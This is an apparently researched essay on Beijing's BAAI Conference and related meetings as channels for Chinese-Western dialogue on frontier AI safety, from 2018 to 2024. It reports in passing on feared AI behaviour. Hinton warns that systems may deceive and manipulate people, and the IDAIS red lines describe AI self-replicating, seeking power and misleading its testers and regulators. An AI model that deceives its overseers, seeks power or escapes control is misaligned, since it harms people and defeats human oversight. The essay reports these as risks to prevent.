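# The BAAI Conference in Beijing as a venue for Chinese-Western dialogue on AI safety

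## What the BAAI Conference is and how it began, 2018 to 2022

The BAAI Conference is an annual meeting on AI research in Beijing, held since 2019 by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. Most of the programme is technical, with sessions on subjects such as machine learning, language processing and chips. Since 2023 the organisers have also brought leading Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss frontier AI risks, meaning severe harms that the most advanced systems might cause, such as large-scale misuse or a loss of human control. The American and Chinese governments treat AI as a field of rivalry, so these sessions raise the question of whether the conference works as a channel of unofficial diplomacy, which depends largely on who runs it.

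### Who stands behind BAAI

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018, with China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor of Beijing, Chen Jining, attending. It came under the "direction and support" of the city government and Beijing's Haidian district, according to *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018). On the same day, the city issued an AI action plan that it had drawn up under the science ministry's guidance (Xinhua, *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry*, 2018). BAAI was the body that would carry out the plan.

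Beijing's science and technology commission and the Haidian government set up the institute, with support from the science ministry, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii. *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) has the fullest list of these backers. It is an issue of ChinAI, the newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, published translations of Chinese writing on AI.

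*Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, describes BAAI as "a private non-profit organization". This may reflect the institute's legal form, which an unsigned online directory entry, labindex's *BAAI*, gives as a "private non-enterprise unit", a Chinese category for non-profit bodies outside the government's own establishment. That listing is plausible but unconfirmed, and even if it is correct, the word "private" misleads an English reader. At the first conference, a vice mayor of Beijing called BAAI a "new-type R&D institution" that the city strongly supported. Beijing now has ten such institutions, which receive long-term, stable support and give researchers more freedom than usual to choose their subjects and spend their funds, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D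 Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). "State-backed" is a better description. BAAI's scientists are not officials and may have real freedom in their research, but the institute exists because two levels of local government wanted it.

By 2021 BAAI had more than 260 people, 94 of them part-time scholars. Above all, it wanted standing. Beijing Daily reported that year that BAAI aimed to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions within a decade and to help make Beijing a leading global centre for AI by 2028.

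### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI addressed a foreign audience some months before it held its first conference. On 25 May 2019 it released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, fifteen short statements on how people should develop, use and govern AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. Endorsers that day included Tsinghua, Peking University, two of the Academy's institutes and an industry alliance.

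Most of the fifteen principles are general, as is typical of such documents (AI should "do good", developers should be responsible). The clause on long-term planning goes further and encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Another clause calls for cooperation across regions and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race". This was unusual in 2019 for a text with such establishment backing. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) said that the drafters had offered no concrete steps for implementation but had still produced something more substantial than the OECD's recent principles, which it called bland.

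Zeng said the Principles reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society" in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The Principles were not binding, but they gave BAAI a public position on advanced AI that foreign researchers could read in English.

### The first conference

The first BAAI Conference opened on 31 October 2019 and lasted two days. About 1,500 people came, including more than 100 invited experts from China, the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the Netherlands. Huanqiu's Chinese report of the opening, *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), states that the organisers wanted the event to become an "academic calling card" for Beijing and for Chinese AI generally, and to extend the city's influence abroad. Prestige was therefore an open aim from the start, so later suspicions that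 the conference serves China's image do not expose a hidden motive, and the more important question is whether it does anything else.

Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, and Yin Yong, a vice mayor of Beijing, gave the opening speeches. Li said that "strong" AI, roughly what others call AGI, was still rather distant. He complained that people tended to "deify" the technology, by which he meant that they mistook the future for the present and came to fear a strong AI that nobody was ready to build. He said people should avoid that fear but pay attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society. Many Western researchers would have agreed with him in 2019. But BAAI had called for research into the risks of superintelligence five months earlier, and the most senior official at its conference was now advising people not to worry about those risks yet.

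One of the nine specialist forums was on AI ethics, *anquan* and governance, according to its Chinese title. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", an ambiguity that causes difficulty throughout this subject, and either translation of the title would be correct. According to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), the word can refer to the extreme risks that English speakers associate with AI safety, but also to cybersecurity or the control of politically sensitive content. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which were meant to keep sensitive or otherwise unlawful content from spreading. A forum with *anquan* in its name might therefore have covered runaway AI, data leaks, or both.

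The foreign speakers at the conference included Wendell Wallach of Yale, Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft and Danit Gal of Cambridge, who all worked on the ethics of technology. The better-known Western guests, such as Christopher Manning of Stanford, came for the technical sessions.

Ding was unimpressed by much of what BAAI said about itself. The dean, Huang Tiejun, had told the conference that the institute had released the world's largest data set for object detection, or finding things in images with software. Ding looked up the paper and found that it came from Megvii, a computer vision company, and that Megvii's chief scientist had supervised it. The paper acknowledged support from BAAI and two older government funding schemes. BAAI was also planning ten joint laboratories with industry, but Ding could not see why a company would choose it over Tsinghua. His reading, which he called cynical,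 was that BAAI's contribution was largely public relations, a way to "let the bureaucrats believe they are doing cool AI things".

He exempted the work on ethics and safety from his criticism. He had covered that work in an earlier issue, probably the one on the Beijing AI Principles.

Later events count against both parts of this judgment. BAAI turned out stronger in engineering than Ding expected. By 2021 it had built Wudao, a language model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is hard to dismiss as public relations. Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) quotes Huang describing the institute's task as "doing what universities can’t do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". But BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research", according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter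 essay that is otherwise fairly sympathetic to Huang. On safety, the institute has done more by hosting events and publishing principles than by conducting research.

### The pandemic editions

The June 2020 conference took place online over four days. A Chinese preview of the programme, *机器学习前沿* (2020), announced 19 forums and free registration for the first time. One forum covered AI ethics, governance and sustainable development, and its title no longer included *anquan*. The German ethicist Christoph Lütge spoke about AI and sustainability on a panel of that name on 22 June, according to TUM's *Vortrag von Prof. Lütge an der Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. The notice gives no year, but the date and the title fit 2020. There was apparently also a closing session on AI safety, privacy and interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs). The only source for it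 is a condensed repost, Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference* (2020), which does not name the speakers or give their arguments.

Less is known about the 2021 conference. It took place, but it is unclear what its speakers said about safety or which Western scientists took part in those discussions.

The 2022 conference, again online, ran from 31 May to 2 June. Beijing Municipal Government's *2022 BAAI Conference to Be Convened on May 31* (2022) announced 26 forums and prominent foreign participants, including the cryptographer Adi Shamir and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. The ethics and governance forum is the best documented of these years because the Tsinghua institute that helped organise it published an account, I-AIIG's *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022). Wallach compared regulation in China, the United States and the European Union. Two researchers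 from Tokyo had surveyed Japanese attitudes to algorithmic bias. Chen Xiaoping, a Chinese computer scientist, listed controllability among the main challenges, which is the closest the account comes to discussing loss of control of AI. Wallach was the only Western speaker it names, and he was already an academic member of the Tsinghua institute.

Western scientists who worried about extreme risks were willing to speak at Beijing events. Tsinghua CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* shows that Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT both spoke by video at another conference there during the pandemic. They may also have spoken at BAAI with little record of it, since the surviving summaries name only a fraction of the hundred or more speakers at each edition.

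BAAI's own leaders were also familiar with the subject. In 2021 Huang and Gao Wen, who sat on BAAI's academic advisory committee, were among seven co-authors of a paper on the risks of AGI. Sheehan quotes its warning that, if an AI system began to improve itself and humans had no adequate countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Logogram finds the paper rambling and in places confused, which is a fair criticism of its technical proposals, but it shows that the concern existed before ChatGPT made it popular. According to Sheehan, such ideas stayed at the margins of Chinese technical and policy debate until 2023, and the conference programmes of these years are consistent with this.

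### Does "Track II" describe it?

In Track I diplomacy, governments talk through their official representatives. In Track II dialogue, people who do not represent their governments, often academics or retired officials, discuss matters of state. Track 1.5 dialogue includes both serving officials and outsiders. The Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957, are the classic example of unofficial talks between rivals.

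Participants in such talks carry ideas back to officials at home and build personal trust that may last even when relations between their governments worsen. They can also test a proposal that no government could yet put forward, because nobody is committed to anything if it fails. All this is easier in small, private meetings, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023.

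The BAAI Conference, by contrast, is large and public, and anyone could register for the 2020 edition free of charge. Its host depends on the state, and officials open it. Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022) reports that a vice mayor spoke again that year, by video. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* lists a deputy science minister and a deputy mayor for 2023. Yin Yong, the vice mayor of 2019, returned as mayor to address the opening in 2025, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). The conference does not fit Track 1.5 either, because the officials in these accounts are all Chinese. The nearest thing to a foreign counterpart in 2019 was van den Hoven, who sat on an EU ethics committee. Strictly, it is a scientific conference with official patronage only on the Chinese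 side.

The conference could still serve some of the purposes of Track II dialogue, most plausibly by carrying ideas to officials, at least in China. Sheehan points out that Chinese academics tend to fill government advisory bodies and have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers. Xue Lan, who closed the 2022 ethics forum with a list of suggestions for governing AI, also chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, so he was well placed to pass on ideas he heard at the conference. But there is no sign that any particular idea reached officials this way in these years. The committee's ethical norms, under which AI should always remain under human control, came out in September 2021, before the forum. The Western speakers were mostly professors with no obvious channel to their own governments.

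It is harder to judge whether the early conferences built trust. Wallach's appearances in 2019 and 2022 suggest that some relationships lasted, but at least two of the first four editions ran online, where people have little chance to talk after a session ends.

A public stage is close to useless for testing proposals. Logogram notes that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines. They can speak with considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view, as was the case with extreme AI risk before 2023. A scientist can therefore say in public that AGI might be dangerous, but cannot discuss which limits on Chinese laboratories Beijing might accept in return for limits on American ones. An American speaker on the same stage would be just as constrained.

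One advantage of a public conference over a private dialogue is its audience. A respected scientist who warns about AI in a closed meeting reaches a few dozen people, while the listeners at BAAI include the students and engineers who will build Chinese systems. Logogram similarly argues that Chinese experts' speeches on AI risk mainly affect opinion within China, since most are in Chinese and for Chinese listeners. Before 2023, however, the BAAI conference included little about the dangers of advanced AI.

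## The 2023 safety forum and how it was reported

In June 2023 BAAI devoted a full day of its conference to AI safety and alignment, which earlier editions had barely covered. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, co-hosted and moderated the forum. The first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, three leading Western AI developers, and from Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI itself.

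### The months before the forum

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Chinese discussion of AI safety grew quickly over the next six months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had founded, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Logogram notes that BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, signed it. Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, also signed.

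Shen (2023) interviewed Zeng for the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao about his signature. Zeng said that AI companies were all building large models but rarely explained how they would prevent harm. He doubted that six months would be enough to think the risks through, but considered it much better than no preparation. He also thought that the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change.

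The Center for AI Safety in the United States issued a second statement in May. It ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Altman and, from China, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who headed an AI institute at Tsinghua. On 8 June, the day before the conference opened, Zhang hosted two other signatories at Tsinghua, Tegmark and David Krueger of Cambridge, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023). Krueger urged people to slow the "AI arms race".

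The warnings also reached Chinese state media and business. On 4 June, Global Times ran Zeng's essay *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), which argued for protecting global safety jointly while sharing AI's benefits. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had spoken on 26 May about the need to avoid losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public reference to that danger by the head of a major Chinese technology company.

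These were only a few people, but they included the head of the institute that hosted the conference and a member of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. By June, a Chinese scientist could talk about extinction in public without seeming eccentric.

### The programme

The conference took place on 9 and 10 June in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. China Policy gives the dates as 9 to 11 June, but Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) gives the 10th as the closing date. More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some online. Yu Yingjie, a deputy mayor, opened the conference with Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who later attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

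About a dozen speakers came from the United States and Britain, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They included people from Nvidia, Anthropic and the image-generation company Midjourney. The Chinese companies with speakers included Huawei and iFlytek, both under US sanctions.

The safety forum took up all of Saturday 10 June. LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a preview published the day before, listed Altman first, at 9 a.m., followed by questions. Stuart Russell was to hold a dialogue with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, and Geoffrey Hinton was to close the day at 4:40 p.m. Yao and Hinton had both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The programme also included Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman; Zhang Bo, one of the founders of Chinese AI research; Christopher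 Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; and the American author Brian Christian. The organisers had scheduled the launch of the Chinese edition of a book on human-machine alignment and a session on the safety of Chinese language models.

The Chinese title of the forum paired *anquan* with the word for alignment. LongPort's English version translates this as "AI Security and Alignment". Because alignment has little to do with censorship or data protection, the ambiguity of *anquan* matters less here than it did in 2019.

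Altman spoke by video. Tegmark was very probably there in person, since he had been at Tsinghua the day before the conference opened. It is unclear whether Russell, Hinton and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, travelled to Beijing. Synced reports that many developers of well-known language models and data sets went there to present their technical work.

The forum involved less exchange than the guest list suggests. The surviving accounts describe separate lectures, apart from Altman's question session and the dialogue between Russell and Yao. A Chinese financial news service also planned to stream the forum live on its app, Weibo and WeChat, so nothing said there would be confidential.

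### Altman's appeal

Altman said that within a decade AGI might surpass human experts in nearly every domain, and that it could eventually produce more than some of the largest companies. He concluded that countries had to manage the risk together. Global Times reported that he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, as an example of how they might do so.

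He proposed that countries agree on norms through an inclusive process and apply the same guardrails to AGI everywhere. He also proposed that they build trust, in a verifiable way, that other countries were developing powerful systems safely. As a first step, he suggested that researchers share more of their safety findings while respecting intellectual property.

The comparison with the IAEA was much more ambitious than this first step, since sharing research does not require an international agency. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites and checks governments' declarations about their nuclear material. Altman did not explain in any of these accounts who would inspect an AI laboratory or what they would look for.

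His appeal to Chinese scientists was more practical. He said alignment was so difficult that it needed "the best minds from around the world", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). He described OpenAI's interest in scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Taking questions, he added that making AI safe also meant understanding what users in different countries wanted, which gave Chinese researchers something particular to contribute.

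However, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so researchers there had no official access to the product they were supposed to help make safer. Altman said the company would open-source more of its models, but he did not specify which or when. He may well have been sincere about alignment, but he made no concessions in Beijing. A few weeks earlier, at the London stop of the same world tour, he had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if proposed AI rules passed, which is hard to reconcile with a call for uniform guardrails.

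### The dispute over control

Hinton had recently left Google, and his closing lecture was partly about computer hardware. On an ordinary computer, the knowledge in a neural network is a set of numbers that can still be used if the machine breaks. Hinton had been studying an alternative he called mortal computation, in which a network relies on the physical peculiarities of its own hardware. This might use far less energy, but the knowledge would work only on that hardware. He also presented the Forward-Forward algorithm, a training method that might suit such hardware and had worked on small image data sets.

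Hinton had come to believe that artificial networks might soon exceed human intelligence. He feared that people would use them to win wars and manipulate voters, and that the systems would become very good at deception. A system that can deceive people can get them to act for it, so it would not need a body to do harm. Hinton knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. He could offer only one "fairly small" advantage, which was that AI systems have not evolved and so may lack the aggressive goals of our ancestors. He had no solution and hoped younger researchers would find one.

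Russell was less impressed by language models. He thought they were one piece of the puzzle of AGI, and that ChatGPT did not really "answer" questions because it did not understand the world. He worried that nobody could connect the inner workings of such systems with their behaviour. Aircraft engineers can show how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but AI developers have no comparable account of a language model. Meanwhile, technology companies were competing without apparent restraint. Russell said humans might lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans.

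Yao, by contrast, said that humans had to solve their own problems before considering how to control AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). He said people should not assume that machines were fair, because a machine's owners might want to change other people's behaviour and could hide that intention in a complex program. He called for a consensus on governance before anyone built AGI or an arms race began.

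Russell and Yao agreed on the urgency, but their concerns have different consequences for diplomacy. China and the United States both lose if a system escapes everyone's control, so they share an interest in preventing it. But a system that obeys its owner perfectly may still threaten everyone else, and the two governments are unlikely to agree on which owners to fear.

LeCun had spoken on the Friday, outside the safety forum. He argued that AI was "nowhere near" human-level intelligence. He said systems trained only on text had no experience of the physical world, and could not reason or plan as people do because they performed a fixed number of computational steps for each output. He contrasted them with infants, who learn within months that objects persist when hidden, and teenagers, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He proposed machines that would learn a model of the world by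 observation, then choose actions by minimising a cost function, which measures how far a result is from the one desired. Because people would design this function, he said, they could make the machines helpful and give them no wish to dominate anyone.

LeCun and Russell held fairly similar views on the limits of language models but differed over whether more capable machines would be easy to control. LeCun's answer assumes that designers can specify an objective that captures what people want, and that a capable system will not find a harmful way to satisfy it. Ensuring both is the alignment problem, so his proposal does not solve it. LeCun also acknowledged that nobody had built the architecture yet. Still, his lecture meant that the conference did not present alarm as the only scientific view, though he and Hinton do not appear to have debated each other.

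Tegmark, who also spoke on the Friday, was more hopeful about understanding existing systems. He promoted mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do. Neuroscientists can record only some of the neurons in a brain, and ethical rules limit their experiments, while a researcher can measure and alter every part of an artificial network. The eventual aim was a system that people could prove trustworthy.

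### The hosts' position

At the forum, Huang Tiejun discussed how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves, and said that people knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) quotes a more reassuring comment from him, that humans and AI were both "unpredictable intelligent systems" and that ethics, laws and regulations already served as norms for humans. But laws work on people partly because no individual is vastly more capable than the society that enforces them, which would not be true of the AI he described at the forum.

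Logogram thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety mainly to place themselves among the world's farsighted scientists, especially when their interest is recent and shallow. This explanation doesn't fit Huang well, since he was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain in 2015. Zhang Bo had also taken a position earlier, saying in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was referring to the unreliability of neural networks, not a takeover by superintelligence.

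BAAI was also promoting its own models. After the opening ceremony, Huang announced Wudao 3.0, an open-source family that included the Aquila language models, with up to 33 billion parameters. Wudao 3.0 did not breach the pause letter, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. BAAI released FlagEval, an evaluation platform with more than 84,000 questions, to measure accuracy, efficiency and robustness. Robustness is relevant to safety, but the platform mostly compared what models could do.

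China Policy gave these releases much more space than the debate on risk. It was sceptical of BAAI's claim that Aquila was the first open-source language model that both allowed commercial use and complied with Chinese data requirements. China Policy could not tell which requirements BAAI meant. Some of the training data came from ordinary internet sources such as Wikipedia, and might not have satisfied the rules on generative AI that regulators had proposed in April.

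### How the press and China-watchers read it

Western coverage focused on Altman. Bloomberg presented his appeal in the context of the technological rivalry between the US and China, and mentioned BAAI's state backing. The Wall Street Journal, as ETCentric summarises it, called the conference one of China's most prominent forums for bringing Chinese and Western researchers together. Trivium China's *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023) was hopeful, and said that technology leaders on both sides of the Pacific wanted more cooperation on AI.

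Global Times also supported cooperation, but blamed the United States for the obstacles to it. After the scientists' warnings, its report turned to the American restrictions on advanced chips of October 2022 and to politicians in Washington who favoured "decoupling" from China. It quoted Tegmark at length on China's growing influence, including his welcome for the Global Security Initiative, a Chinese government foreign policy programme. It named Hinton and LeCun without reporting what they said, and did not mention Russell. The report conveyed that famous foreigners respected China's role in AI, but explained very little about why some of them thought the technology might escape control.

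Two weeks later, Science and Technology Daily drew on that coverage and credited Global Times, but it quoted Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, differently. Global Times had quoted him as saying that "geopolitical tensions" could make international rules difficult. In the later article, he blames people in the United States for "hyping" a China threat. He may have said both, but similar language about the "China threat" appears in the first report as the newspaper's own comment, so an editor may have attributed the newspaper's words to him.

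Writing in August 2024, Sheehan places the forum early in a series of events that includes Yao's increasingly urgent public statements and an October 2023 paper on extreme AI risks by Yao, Hinton and others. That month, Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists joined foreign colleagues at the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao and Russell were among its conveners.

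The forum looks like part of a real change in elite scientific opinion, but the fact that it came first does not show that it caused the later events. Yao had been raising safety concerns in talks since about 2020, and Sheehan mentions the forum in a single sentence. At most, sharing a stage in June may have made it easier for Yao and Russell to work together in October.

### Concordia AI as a source

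Much of what English readers know about the forum, and about Chinese work on AI safety, comes from Concordia AI. Its founder, Brian Tse, was on the programme under his Chinese name, Xie Minxi. The organisation describes itself as independent, with no affiliation to or funding from any government or political group. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says that none of this work was connected with the report. It also lists an appointment as deputy chief expert on a safety committee of China's AI industry alliance, which four central government departments oversee. Concordia AI may be financially independent of the state, but it depends on good relations with bodies close to the state.

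By May 2024 the newsletter had more than 700 subscribers, including people at AI laboratories, governments and think tanks. Tse gave the first *State of AI Safety in China* report, from October 2023, to other participants at the Bletchley summit. Concordia AI also briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Tony Blair Institute. Jeffrey Ding, who had been sceptical of BAAI in 2019, recommended it in his newsletter.

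A problem with Concordia AI as a source is that it reports on events it helps to run. Its account of the BAAI forum consists of four favourable highlights, with no criticism of the speakers and no mention of disagreement. In December 2023 it chaired a session at a conference organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, then called that conference "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China" in its own write-up. In 2024 it hosted a forum in Shanghai and reported on that too. Promoting international cooperation is one of its stated aims, so it has a reason to show foreigners that Chinese experts take the risks seriously. Wendell Wallach, a past BAAI speaker, hosted Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), in which Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng presented the organisation's work as a response to people who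 claimed that China did not care about AI safety.

Concordia AI's reports cover frontier AI risks and leave out military AI and most questions of data security and cybersecurity. Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in the six months to May 2024, up from about six a month in the seven months before. The increase is informative, but someone who reads only about frontier safety can easily overestimate how important it is in Chinese policy, where *anquan* more often means control of content and data.

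Concordia AI's 2024 report finds that national leaders were promoting safety and development together "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and that Chinese laboratories had disclosed little testing for extreme risks. These findings do not flatter Concordia AI's hosts, so their inclusion makes its factual reporting more credible than its judgments about the importance of particular events. The report also counts eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and the West since 2022, two of them mainly about frontier safety. It discusses IDAIS as one of those two but mentions the BAAI forum only in a list of Concordia AI's own activities.

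## 2024: red lines, a proposed Chinese safety institute and the evidence of policy influence

In March 2024 BAAI co-hosted the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a small private meeting where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a joint text, something BAAI's public conference had never produced. In June, Chinese speakers at the BAAI Conference welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies advanced AI and tests it for dangerous abilities. By February 2025 China had a rough equivalent, with BAAI as a member. This sequence is the best evidence that BAAI's events have influenced Chinese policy, but other causes could explain most of it.

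### The red lines meeting

The scientists met on 10 and 11 March at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, organised the meeting with BAAI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the first day, the participants compared research plans, discussed regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. FAR.AI reports that the officials were enthusiastic but does not name them.

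Twenty-four people signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* (2024). They included the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Other Chinese signatories included Xue Lan of Tsinghua, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang. Zhang Peng of the start-up Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed, although neither had previously expressed much concern about frontier risks.

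IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system should be unable to copy itself, improve itself or create another system at least as capable unless people explicitly approve and help.
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
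- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross any of the other lines.

The other four limits depend on the last one, because a system that can fool its testers may pass a test for any of them. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are open to interpretation. The signatories knew this, and called for methods of measuring the red lines before systems came close to crossing them. They had little time to do this for cyberattacks. AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that participants at a later IDAIS meeting, held in London in April 2026, warned that groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level methods of attack within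 a year.

The Beijing signatories also outlined how to enforce the red lines. Governments would require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. An international audit would check each country's rules against a global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. The signatories asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

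This was much more specific than Sam Altman's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency at the 2023 forum. Market access would give countries a strong reason to comply, though the signatories did not say who would have the authority to withhold it. The statement was not binding, and Concordia AI notes that Zhipu and ByteDance did not commit to any concrete safety measures.

This meeting produced a text partly because of its format. Two dozen people can negotiate wording in a day, especially if some already know one another. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua as signatories of the statements from Oxford in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. The BAAI Conference has many more speakers, and they do not have to agree on anything.

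IDAIS also came closer to Track 1.5 diplomacy than the conference has. Chinese officials joined the second day, and Concordia AI counts British government officials among the signatories. Slashdot's press summary, *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, described the Chinese officials' presence as "tacit official endorsement". That seems too strong, since officials can attend a meeting just to listen. An organiser reported that they were enthusiastic, but the privacy that let them speak freely also makes it hard for outsiders to check what they said.

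The consensus had limits even among the signatories. Later that month Zhang Hongjiang suggested spending at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research funds on safety, well short of the third he had just endorsed. In February 2025 Fu Ying publicly disagreed with Bengio about open-source models, which Bengio considers potentially catastrophic as they become more powerful. Fu accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. The five red lines do not settle that dispute, which matters a great deal to China because many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese.

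### The June panel

At BAAI's public conference that June, the heads of four Chinese start-ups discussed safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). Baichuan's chief executive compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. The head of Moonshot AI raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Zhipu's chief executive pointed to the safety commitments the company had signed at an international summit in Seoul the month before, while ModelBest's was more concerned about models deployed in robots. Their remarks carry a different weight from a professor's because they run companies that build advanced models, but the remarks alone don't show what those companies did about safety.

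*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, traces how China came to set up a counterpart to the British and American institutes. It reports "no immediate indication" that China might do so until a panel of Chinese and Western participants at the same conference. Several of the Chinese panellists responded to comments by Max Tegmark with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute.

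The account is very short and does not name the Chinese panellists, quote anyone or explain what Tegmark had proposed. The panellists may have been advisers with access to ministers, or scientists responding politely to a guest. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a report from an American think tank, names Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna among the foreign speakers at BAAI's 2023 and 2024 safety forums, but does not mention this exchange. Concordia AI's review of 2024 covers the start-up heads but not the panel.

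The exchange probably happened much as described, since Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. It is less clear whether the exchange was the first sign of a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues say that rumours about one spread in the months after July 2024, but Sheehan wrote that August that such rumours had circulated "throughout 2024". If Sheehan is right, influential people may have been lobbying for an institute before Tegmark raised it.

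Two of the three Carnegie authors, Elmgren and Guest, had given a different example a few months earlier. Their *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (November 2024) cites a July conference at which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for China to establish an institute and join the growing international network. The paper does not name the conference, which was probably the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Yao was at a Tsinghua forum there on 4 July, according to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), and Zhang took part in Concordia AI's forum the next day. Unlike the June panellists, these two advocates are named, and Yao is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China.

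### The Third Plenum and the rival bids

The Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July. Party leaders use this meeting, held about once every five years, to set out economic and social policy. The official English translation of their decision includes a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds closer to regulation.

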